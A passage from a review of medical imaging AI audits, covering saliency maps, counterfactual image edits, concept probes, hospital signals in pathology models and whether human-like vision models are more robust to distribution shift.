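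Five common attribution methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark in all three cases, even for networks that had never seen it in training. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the saliency maps highlighted that area, while the version of the training data explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. A bright arrow on an X-ray could therefore stand out on a saliency map whether or not the model relies on it. Editing the image provides better evidence because it tests whether the output changes, but it doesn't measure how much of the lost accuracy a cue accounts for.

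### Dermatologists and altered images

The most thorough audit of expert agreement used altered photographs instead of maps. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five models that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, and the others came from academic research and a competition. A journal published the work later that year as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

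For each photograph, an image generator made one version that the model scored as benign and another that it scored as malignant. In training, the generator minimized the sum of three terms:

- a realism term, from a second network that tried to tell generated images from real ones
- a similarity term, which penalized the generator if it could not recover the original photograph from the altered one
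- an output term, which penalized it if the model's score was far from the target

DeGrave and colleagues gave the similarity term a weight of 3, compared with 100 in an earlier version of the method, so that the changes would be large enough for people to see. They also stopped the generator from making changes that didn't affect the model's score.

Two dermatologists then independently compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version the model considered malignant. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. They had no fixed list to work from, so they could name cues that nobody had suspected.

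For all five models, the most common difference was how dark the lesion was, which dermatologists also consider. Some models responded to other accepted signs, such as an irregular network of pigment or a blue-white veil over the lesion. But the models also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its texture, hair, brown spots and pinkness. The researchers found no medical literature establishing that dermatologists commonly use these signs.

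To check one of these findings, the researchers changed the color of 20,260 images and ran the models again. Pinker images made DeepDerm, an academic model, give lower melanoma scores, by up to 0.17 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The same change made Scanoma, one of the apps, give higher scores. The researchers didn't measure how this affected accuracy. They had already found that all five models performed poorly on a separate set of photographs from Stanford's clinics. Color might have contributed, but those photographs also included more varied skin tones and rarer diseases.

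Every model used both accepted and doubtful cues, so a simple pass or fail would be hard to justify. The dermatologists' counts don't measure how much each cue mattered, because how often they noted a cue also depends on how common it is, what the generator tends to draw and how easily a person notices it. Some of the doubtful cues may be useful. Brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body the lesion is.

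The results do support narrower predictions about particular changes. If a clinic's lighting makes photographs pinker, DeepDerm should miss more melanomas and Scanoma should raise more false alarms. But the measured effect depends on the accuracy metric. If every score at the clinic fell by 0.17, the AUC wouldn't change, but a fixed cutoff for referring patients would miss more cancers.

The audit also allows a rough comparison between agreement and accuracy, though across only five models. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, but other models were more accurate. The competition model was the most accurate on ordinary clinical photographs, even though it had trained only on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying skin scope. An academic model called ModelDerm agreed with the dermatologists less than chance would predict on dermoscopic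 images and was also the least accurate on them. It had never trained on such images, which could explain both results.

### Searching for concepts automatically

Dermatologists don't have time to compare thousands of altered images for every new model. The Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes a system that automates part of this work. Kim and colleagues trained MONET on 105,550 skin images with matching text from medical articles and textbooks. Given an image and a term such as "ulcer", it scores how well they match. On 21 concepts that experts had labeled, its average AUC was 0.766, compared with 0.692 for a network trained directly on such labels. Its scores are therefore useful for finding patterns across many images, but they are often wrong for individual images.

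Kim and colleagues first used MONET to audit data. They compared malignant and benign images from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona and found that redness was associated with benign lesions in Vienna and malignant ones in Barcelona. Dermatologists use redness (erythema) as an expert concept, yet its relationship with the diagnosis reversed between the two hospitals. The argument that expert concepts are stable doesn't hold here, unless the difference came from the cameras or lighting rather than the patients' skin.

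They then trained models at each hospital and tested them at the other. The Vienna model's AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.707 in Barcelona, and the Barcelona model's fell from 0.844 to 0.741 in Vienna. To look for the cause, they grouped similar images and used MONET to name the concepts that distinguished groups with many errors from similar groups with few. Several of the Vienna model's worst groups contained reddish images. In one, the model called 55 of 74 malignant lesions benign, which is consistent with it having learned to treat redness as a sign of a benign lesion.

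Developers could in principle have used the data comparison to anticipate the problem before training a model, but it required diagnoses from both hospitals. A developer who has those can measure the model's accuracy at the second hospital. The link between redness and the errors is also a correlation, and other differences between the two hospitals' images could explain the errors. To show that redness caused them, the researchers would need to change the redness of the images and see whether the errors disappeared.

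Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, tested a similar method on chest X-rays after deliberately creating three kinds of failure. In one, they trained a classifier on data in which X-rays showing medical devices usually showed no collapsed lung. Their method searched for groups of errors using combinations of the images, radiology reports and scan records. In the group it found, 54% to 64% of the top ten images came from patients affected by the shortcut, compared with 47% of all misclassified images. The improvement was small, although words such as "tube" and "line" consistently appeared among the terms the method picked out. The method did much better when the classifier had been trained on too few side-view X-rays of enlarged hearts, with 62% to 91% of the top ten images coming from the affected patients,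 compared with 30% of all misclassified images.

Other researchers have also automated the specialist's judgment. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents view images that activate a particular feature of a collapsed-lung classifier. They rate the feature from 0 (clear evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue, such as a medical device). This makes it practical to review far more features, but the agents' ratings are only a substitute for radiologists' ratings, so someone would have to compare the two.

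### Erasing the finding

Recent audits have examined vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on standard benchmarks overstates how much these models use the image. The models can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models by removing the evidence for a diagnosis. They took 219 images in which experts had outlined a lesion, such as a polyp in the bowel, and used an image-editing tool to fill the outlined area with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion alone. They then asked each model whether the lesion was present and calculated an "evidence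 sensitivity gap":

gap = share of erased images answered "absent" − share of control images answered "absent".

Both shares also include cases where the model refers the question to someone else. A model that answers "absent" every time, or whenever it detects an edit, has a gap of 1 − 1 = 0. A model that responds only to the lesion has a gap of 1.

The nine models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the original images, but they still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased. Their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Some erasures may have left traces of the lesion, so specialists reviewed 36 and accepted 20. The models still reported a lesion in 43% of those 20. They probably inferred the lesion from the question or the surrounding anatomy. They did make some use of the image, since none of them reported a lesion in a blank one.

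Gurram and colleagues then trained a smaller model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in the same way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and had a gap of 0.76, so it would have passed the audit easily. They also tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp in view. Its gap on these was only 0.24, the same as before the training. On new datasets, it reported only 8.3% of erased lesions, but it recognized only 48% of real ones, compared with 74% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

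MedScope-4B is a rare case of a model that auditors followed up after it passed the edited test, and its success did not carry over to ordinary images. The result shows the risk of training a model on the same test later used to evaluate it. A model that passed without such training might do better. A second version, also trained on unedited images, had a gap of 0.61 on pairs from a hospital outside its training data. It reported 22% of the erased lesions in the new datasets, more than MedScope-4B had, so it looked worse on the edited test.

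Altered images can also mislead auditors when the alteration changes more than intended. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built a generator to change one property of an X-ray, and used its images to detect a shortcut in a classifier. When they changed whether the X-rays passed through the patient from the front or the back, a checking classifier identified the new view 99.6% of the time, but its prediction about fluid around the lung matched the original only 72.6% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be the checking classifier's mistakes. But if the generator did add or remove fluid, an auditor could mistake a correct response to the fluid for reliance on the view. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* extends the use of altered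 images to cancer slides, where the same risk applies.

### The problem of auditing known failures

These audits show that medical models use shortcuts and that auditors can find them. They provide much less evidence about how often a model that passes an audit later performs well. Zech and colleagues and the COVID-19 researchers started from models whose accuracy had already fallen. Liu and colleagues kept only classifiers that were at least ten points less accurate on the affected patients. Kim and colleagues validated MONET's model audits by planting a shortcut each time. In 100 such tests, MONET ranked the planted concept first in 59% and among the top three in 89%. These figures measure how often an audit catches a known problem, but they don't measure its false alarm rate.

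Passing an audit means little if almost every model fails it, including those that will work well. Suppose 30 of 100 models will do badly at a new hospital, and an audit flags 27 of them. If it also flags 63 of the 70 models that will do well, only ten models pass, and three of those will do badly. The risk is then 30% whether or not a model passes. If the audit instead flags only seven of the 70 good models, 66 models pass and about 5% of them will do badly. An audit of only the 30 bad models would flag 27 in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

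False alarms could be common. The dermatology audit found doubtful cues in all five models, so rejecting every model with such a cue would have ruled out all of them. *MedQA-MM* (2026) screened medical exam images for devices and other materials that might give away the answer. Reviewers confirmed nine of the 1,347 suspected cases as shortcut risks and considered 48 borderline. A model could use the cue in those nine cases, but the screening doesn't show that any model did.

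An audit verdict may also apply only to one model at one hospital. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, compared three models on X-rays from three institutions, using each institution's own labels. For the two main models, the rate of false alarms differed significantly in 23 of 36 comparisons, and the rate of missed findings in 24 of 36. Only about a third of the significant differences appeared in both models, even though both were given the same images. Yu and colleagues did not examine which cues the models used, but they concluded that hospitals need to check a model again whenever the site or the way of questioning it changes.

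To learn how well passing an audit predicts generalization, researchers would have to audit a varied set of models, record the verdicts, and then test all the models, including those that passed, at other hospitals.

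## Do expert-like explanations predict accuracy at another hospital?

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) came close to running such a test in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks in six ways, measured how well each network's attribution maps overlapped with a region that people had marked as relevant, and tested every network on data in which a shortcut from training had been reversed. If expert-like maps indicate a reliable model, the networks with the most overlap should also have been the most accurate.

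### Overlap and accuracy when a shortcut reverses

One of the six methods was ordinary training. The other five used a mask, an outline of the relevant part of each training image, to discourage the network from using anything outside it:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask, so the network sees only noise there.
- ActDiff shows the network the full image, but penalizes it if its activations differ from those for the shuffled copy.
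- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell from the activations whether the pixels were shuffled, and trains the main network to prevent this.
- GradMask and RRR ("right for the right reasons") penalize the network if small changes to pixels outside the mask would affect its output.

ActDiff, for example, minimizes

error on the answer + λ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖,

where o(x) is the activations for the full image, o(x_masked) is the activations for the shuffled copy and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

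The simplest task was to tell artificial images with one cross from images with two. In training, a small box sat in the bottom left corner of every one-cross image and the bottom right corner of every two-cross image. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0, so it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross test images the wrong way round. Networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses generally had a higher AUC, but the networks given masked training did well even though their maps still highlighted the box.

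The other two tasks used real X-rays. In one, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from a Spanish collection called PadChest and most of the healthy ones came from the NIH. In the other, 90% of the pneumonia cases had the same view, meaning that the X-rays passed through the chest in the same direction. Both links reversed in the test. These are the averages over ten random seeds, with overlap measured as IoU:

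| Training method | Enlarged heart, AUC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The ordinary pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.20, so it ranked the healthy patient above the sick one in 80% of pairs. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, although its maps overlapped slightly less with the pneumonia. GradMask had the most overlap, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but masked training had the highest AUC with slightly less overlap than the ordinary network.

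Across the six methods, the correlation between overlap and AUC is 0.40 for enlarged hearts and −0.21 for pneumonia. Viviano and colleagues also tried two other kinds of attribution map, and across all three kinds the correlation ranges from 0.19 to 0.49 for enlarged hearts and from −0.70 to −0.12 for pneumonia. With only six methods, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero. When the researchers plotted every network separately, they found no positive relationship in either X-ray task.

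The experiment has weaknesses as a test of agreement with experts. The heart mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the researchers expected the two collections to differ, so a high overlap didn't mean that a network relied on the heart. The pneumonia masks were boxes around the disease, but overlap was so low for every network that there was little variation to correlate with accuracy. If the boxes covered 15% of a typical image, a map that highlighted a random 15% of the image would have an overlap of about 0.08, close to most of the figures in the table.

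Viviano and colleagues point out that their datasets were small, the shifts were large and the masks may contain confounders. They also used data in which the shortcut had already reversed to decide when to stop training, which a developer couldn't do before deployment. Because both their validation and test data had the reversed shortcut, the results don't show whether overlap would have added anything to in-distribution accuracy.

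### Inaccurate maps or the wrong description?

A network could be accurate despite poor overlap because the attribution map misrepresents what the network uses. Alternatively, location may be the wrong thing to measure, since a network can rely on a scanner artifact that lies inside the lung.

Attribution maps are often inaccurate even for good classifiers. Researchers used Stanford's CheXpert X-rays to compare seven attribution methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding, with other radiologists' outlines as the reference. The best method, Grad-CAM, overlapped with the reference 24% less than the radiologists did on average, and 76% less for lung lesions. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, though it beat the radiologists on two findings. The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.97), but the brightest point on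 its map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have inferred some devices from other signs, so a miss isn't necessarily an error in the map. The test images came from the same hospital as the training images, so the comparison doesn't show whether networks with better maps generalize better.

The pneumonia task also gives a reason to doubt that the location of an explanation predicts accuracy at another hospital. The direction of the X-rays changes how the lungs look, as well as the shoulders and abdomen. A network that looked only at the lungs could therefore still identify the view and use it as a shortcut, even if its explanation overlapped perfectly with the lungs. Similarly, a network could use the color of a skin lesion or the stain on a tissue slide as a shortcut while looking in the right place.

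Occlusion, one of Viviano and colleagues' attribution methods, helps to separate the two explanations. It blanks out one square of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, so it measures the network's response directly. By this measure, ActDiff's overlap on pneumonia was 0.04, half the ordinary network's 0.08. This suggests that ActDiff networks did respond to areas outside the boxes, despite the penalty. The researchers think that filters learned inside the boxes may also respond to similar patterns elsewhere. But real X-rays don't contain blank squares, so the networks may have been responding partly to the blanks.

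### Can explanations reveal an unknown shortcut?

Even inaccurate explanations might be useful if they alerted people to an unsuspected shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

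They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. For hand X-rays with a tag, the maps of networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the attribution method. The maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. So a map can help confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but it can also suggest one the network doesn't use, as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

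Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median score was 4 among people who saw only its predictions, and 3 among people who also saw an attribution map, TCAV concept scores or the most influential training images. When the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts, the median was 2 among those who saw TCAV scores and still 3 or 4 in the other groups.

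Radiologists might be better at noticing a suspicious cue in an X-ray than these participants were with dogs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues, more favorably, that some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

### Measuring what a model encodes about patients

A developer could measure how strongly a model encodes information that experts consider irrelevant to the diagnosis, rather than look for expert concepts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built KnoBo, did this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the training method and its settings. They used probes to measure how strongly each network encoded patients' age, race or sex, then tested the networks on five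 collections of X-rays from elsewhere.

The main outcome was the fairness gap, the difference between two groups of patients in how often a network misses disease. On the Boston X-rays, networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five reported cases. However, a small gap in Boston didn't reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was as high as 0.98, but it was negative in five. In a separate example, a network trained at Stanford wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate there, but in Boston its rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women.

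Yang and colleagues then compared eight rules a developer could use to choose a network using only Boston data, considering only networks whose AUC there was close to the best. On average across 42 combinations of outside collection, diagnosis and demographic attribute, choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps on outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The reported p-value, about 10⁻⁹³, overstates the certainty of this result. A comparison of 42 combinations couldn't produce such a small value, so it probably comes from comparing 1,000 resampled averages, and resampling doesn't add evidence.

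This is still a good test of prediction, because the researchers held ordinary accuracy roughly constant and chose each network without using the outside data. But demographic encoding predicts fairness, not accuracy. AUC in Boston already correlated strongly with AUC elsewhere in every combination, so demographic encoding could add little to a prediction of accuracy.

The skin model that encoded age also showed that encoding an attribute is different from relying on it. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and that a model may need some of it. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about sex, which directly affects the risk of breast cancer. A low score on a demographic probe is therefore not always desirable, even if it was a useful guide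 in their experiment.

### Hospital signals in tissue slides

Research on tissue slides has measured hospital signals instead of demographic ones. Pathology foundation models are large networks that turn small patches of a slide into lists of numbers, which a simpler classifier can use for diagnosis. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a "robustness index" for these numbers. The index takes the 50 patches most similar to a given patch and compares how strongly they match it in cancer type and in hospital. An index above 1 means that the match in cancer type is stronger. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that only one of the ten models in the robustness index study scored above 1, and that the hospital could be predicted from nine of the models with 93% to 99% accuracy.

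*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 20 models. Its benchmark, also used in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), covers 28 biological classes from 34 hospitals. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 and that none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.69).

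To predict accuracy, the hospital signal has to affect the diagnosis. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this with six foundation models and four cancer tasks, using slides from two hospitals for each task. They varied how closely the diagnosis was associated with the hospital in training, as measured by Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. In the test data, V was always 0. If b(V) is a model's test accuracy after training at a given V, averaged over the two diagnoses, its overall score is the area under the curve:

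area = 0.25 × [b(0)/2 + b(0.25) + b(0.5) + b(0.75) + b(1)/2].

The table lists the models with the weakest hospital signals first and those with the strongest last. Virchow2 and UNI2 were in between. The scores are for one of the two methods that the researchers used to combine patches into a diagnosis:

| Model | Skin | Lymph nodes | Breast | Lung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
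| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 76.5 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| KAIKO | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 |

On average, models with weaker hospital signals did better. But KEEP's advantage comes entirely from the breast and lung tasks, and it had the lowest score on lymph nodes. The area also combines ordinary accuracy with robustness, so a model that was more accurate at every V would score higher even if it relied on the hospital just as much. These averages therefore don't show that the hospital signal predicts anything beyond ordinary accuracy. CONCH and KEEP were the only models trained on text as well as images, which might explain both their weaker hospital signals and their higher averages.

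Reducing the hospital signal didn't reliably help. When Carretero and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals, the area fell in 34 of 48 comparisons.

The robustness index silently leaves out patches without suitable neighbors, so two models' scores may be based on different patches (*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, 2026). Developers can also train for a better score. The fine-tuning method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised the index of every model tested, by 0.05 to 0.37. As with the model that learned to pass the erased-lesion test, a high score may be weaker evidence of robustness once developers have trained for it.

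### Estimating accuracy from shuffled images

A probe can only look for an irrelevant property that someone has named. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, avoid this by removing the relevant information instead. They randomly rearrange the pixels of each X-ray, which destroys the anatomy but preserves the number of dark and bright pixels. A radiologist can't read the result. If a network trained on shuffled images can still predict disease in other shuffled images, it is probably using something like a scanner's contrast settings. The estimated performance at another hospital is

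estimated AUC = ordinary AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5.

The formula takes a model's ordinary AUC and subtracts the amount by which a network trained on shuffled images beats guessing (an AUC of 0.5). For example, a COVID-19 detector had an ordinary AUC of 0.99, and a network trained on shuffled images reached 0.80. The formula gives about 0.69, and the detector's actual AUC on outside data was 0.64.

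Ong Ly and colleagues tried this on X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and hospital discharge notes. Across their eleven comparisons, the ordinary AUC differed from the outside AUC by an average of 0.17, while the formula's estimate differed by 0.05. The estimate was only slightly more accurate than guessing 0.70 every time, which would have been off by about 0.06, because the outside AUCs were all between 0.58 and 0.77. The worst estimate was for heart recordings, where the formula gave 0.52 and the outside AUC was 0.70.

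The method assumes cues that survive pixel shuffling won't work at other hospitals. To check this, the researchers took the networks trained on shuffled images and tested them on shuffled images from the outside hospitals, where the average AUC was only 0.52. Obesity may create an exception, because it raises the risk of an enlarged heart and might also change the overall brightness of an X-ray. A network could then learn a medically meaningful cue from shuffled pixels. The method can also miss shortcuts that depend on shape or position and don't change the brightness values.

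The estimate describes a dataset and a type of network, not a specific model a hospital might buy. Suppose two networks of the same type, trained on the same dataset, have equal ordinary accuracy, but one relies on lung findings and the other on the scanner. Both would get the same estimate, because the shuffled AUC comes from a separate network. A developer could therefore use the method to detect a possible problem with a dataset, but not to choose between the two networks.

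Testing a network on another hospital's data isn't a perfect check either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* notes that the same shortcut may be present at both hospitals, in which case a network that relies on it would pass the test.

### Which signal predicts better?

Measures of irrelevant information have predicted performance on new data better than attribution overlap has, but none of these studies compared irrelevant information with expert concepts in the same models. The strongest direct evidence on the difference comes from Adebayo and colleagues' experiments on hand X-rays. They calculated TCAV scores for clinical concepts in normal networks and in networks that relied on the hospital tag, and the two sets of scores did not differ significantly. When they tested for the tag itself, the difference was clear. An auditor who checked only for the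 right clinical concepts could therefore have approved a network that would make mistakes because of a hospital tag.

In the earlier example with one finding and one scanner mark, relying more on the finding meant relying less on the mark, so measuring either would have been enough. But a real network can encode many clinical concepts, and a shortcut can still override them. A low score for one irrelevant property also doesn't rule out reliance on others.

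A network's reliance on irrelevant cues is most informative when considered alongside its ordinary accuracy. If a network is accurate and a thorough search finds little reliance on irrelevant cues, most of its accuracy must come from something else, which is more likely to be relevant to the disease. Low reliance on irrelevant cues alone could mean that the network has learned very little.

Yang and colleagues' selection test is the only one of these experiments that deliberately limits differences in ordinary accuracy, but its outcome was fairness. Ong Ly and colleagues' results allow a rough check with accuracy as the outcome. Across their eleven comparisons, the partial correlation between shuffled AUC and outside AUC, controlling for ordinary AUC, is about −0.65. Models tended to do worse elsewhere than their ordinary AUC would suggest when the diagnosis was easier to predict from shuffled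 data. This is weak evidence, because the comparisons involve different diseases and six of them reuse the same three X-ray collections. It also concerns which datasets produce unreliable models, not which of several equally accurate models a hospital should choose.

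## Are vision models that see more like people more robust?

Viviano and colleagues compared only six training methods, too few to show whether expert-like explanations predict accuracy. Researchers working with everyday photographs have compared dozens or hundreds of models at once. They measure resemblance to human perception, meaning how similar a model's judgments or representations are to those of the general public, rather than agreement with experts. Some kinds of resemblance correlate with some kinds of robustness, but no overall measure of resemblance has been found to strongly predict robustness.

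### Why researchers need many models

To test whether a score predicts robustness, researchers need many models, because any two could be unusual. But a large comparison can produce a misleading correlation if the models differ in other ways. Suppose 50 models learned from a million labeled photographs and another 50 from hundreds of millions of captioned ones. The first 50 all match people's judgments about 45% of the time and recognize about 30% of sketches, while the other 50 match people 55% of the time and recognize 60% of sketches. Across all 100 models, matching people would correlate almost perfectly with recognizing sketches, even if the two were unrelated within each group. The score would only indicate which data a model had learned from. That might help a hospital buying a model whose maker kept the data secret, but the maker already knows which data it used.

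Training data affect how closely vision models resemble people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that models matched human similarity judgments substantially better when trained on captioned images or on datasets larger and more varied than ImageNet. Architecture made less difference. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* describes the same pattern in research that compares models with brain activity and behavior. Differences in architecture can still confound comparisons between resemblance and robustness, because architecture affects robustness too. Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), found that many previously reported correlations between biases and generalization disappeared when they compared only models with the same architecture.

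### Similarity judgments and a U-shaped curve

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, the study of 491 vision models mentioned earlier, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely the models resemble people, using more than 425,000 judgments of how similar two pictures are, collected from 1,200 people. They began with a theory about few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from a handful of examples.

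In the theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is *a* closer to *b* than to *c*?" Suppose the student's own representation would give the opposite answer to a share ε of these questions. Each answer then carries

C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information, and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C(ε). If ε is 0.1, each answer carries 0.53 bits, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one who always agrees with the teacher. If ε is 0.5, the answers carry no information. If ε is 0.9, they carry 0.53 bits again, because the student can simply reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, in which models that resemble people very much or very little learn faster than those in between.

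Sucholutsky and Griffiths found such a curve for few-shot learning and for robustness to distribution shift. They used three variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains photographs that most ImageNet models misclassify, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. These are the average accuracies of three groups of five models:

| Resemblance to people | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
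|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Closest to average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The differences are large, but the groups also differ in ordinary accuracy. When the researchers controlled for accuracy on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.11 and 0.24, so resemblance explained at most about 6% of the remaining variation. These correlations were calculated with the squared distance from average resemblance, so a model that is unusually unlike people counts the same as one that is unusually like them. Without squaring, the correlations were slightly weaker for renditions and sketches and stronger for ImageNet-A. A developer choosing between models with low and average resemblance would often do better with the less human-like one.

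The theory may not explain the left side of the U. It predicts that the bottom of the curve is where a model agrees with people on half of the questions, as it would by answering randomly. The researchers instead tested for a bottom at the average model. These are the same point only if the average model agrees with people no more often than chance. The high scores of some of the least human-like models may instead be due to a few unusual families. All the models in one family, BEiT, bore very little resemblance to people and were good at few-shot learning.

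Because the models cluster by family, the 491 models also provide much less evidence than 491 independent ones would. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy doesn't remove the effect of training data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet tended both to resemble people more and to be better at few-shot learning.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper ruled out architecture as an explanation by comparing 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained. None were trained on outside data. The researchers measured three biases that distinguish most models from people, the best known of which concerns shape and texture.

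The test for this bias uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. Shape bias is the number of answers that name the shape, divided by the number that name either the shape or the texture. A model that names the shape in 20 images, the texture in 60 and something else in 20 has a shape bias of 20/80, or 0.25. People average 0.96.

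Among 48 models, those with a higher, more human-like shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no major exceptions. On shifted data, the pattern depended on the type of training. Some models were trained adversarially, on images that an algorithm had altered slightly to fool them. Among these, accuracy on sketches and renditions and resistance to attacks both peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5, well below the human level. Among the other models, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches and renditions but had no clear relationship with resistance to noise, blur or attacks.

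The second bias concerns fine and coarse detail. People can hardly recognize images that contain only their finest detail, but models that could recognize some of them tended to do better on every kind of test except adversarial attacks. Even the best models recognized only 9% of these images on average, so fine detail at most supplemented other cues. The third bias is the range of detail that a viewer needs to recognize an object, which is narrower for people than for models. This bias correlated with ordinary accuracy and with resistance to attacks in opposite directions. Gavrikov and Keuper concluded that no single bias predicts generalization as a whole. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.79 to the average of most of the other benchmarks.

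This result is weaker evidence against shape bias than it looks, because the researchers didn't control for ordinary accuracy. In an invented example, shape bias has a correlation of −0.6 with ordinary accuracy and −0.2 with accuracy on new data, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.8. The partial correlation between shape bias and accuracy on new data, controlling for ordinary accuracy, is then about +0.58. Among equally accurate models, those with more shape bias would do better on new data, even though they do worse overall. A human-like bias could therefore help predict robustness when combined with ordinary accuracy, even if it is a useless guide by itself.

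### Brain and behavior benchmarks

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) searched more widely for a measure that predicts robustness. They took 118 models and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that tests how closely models match human behavior and recordings from the visual cortex of primates, and how well they perform engineering tasks such as recognizing distorted images. They then attacked each model with AutoAttack, a set of four algorithms that look for tiny changes to an image that make the model misclassify it.

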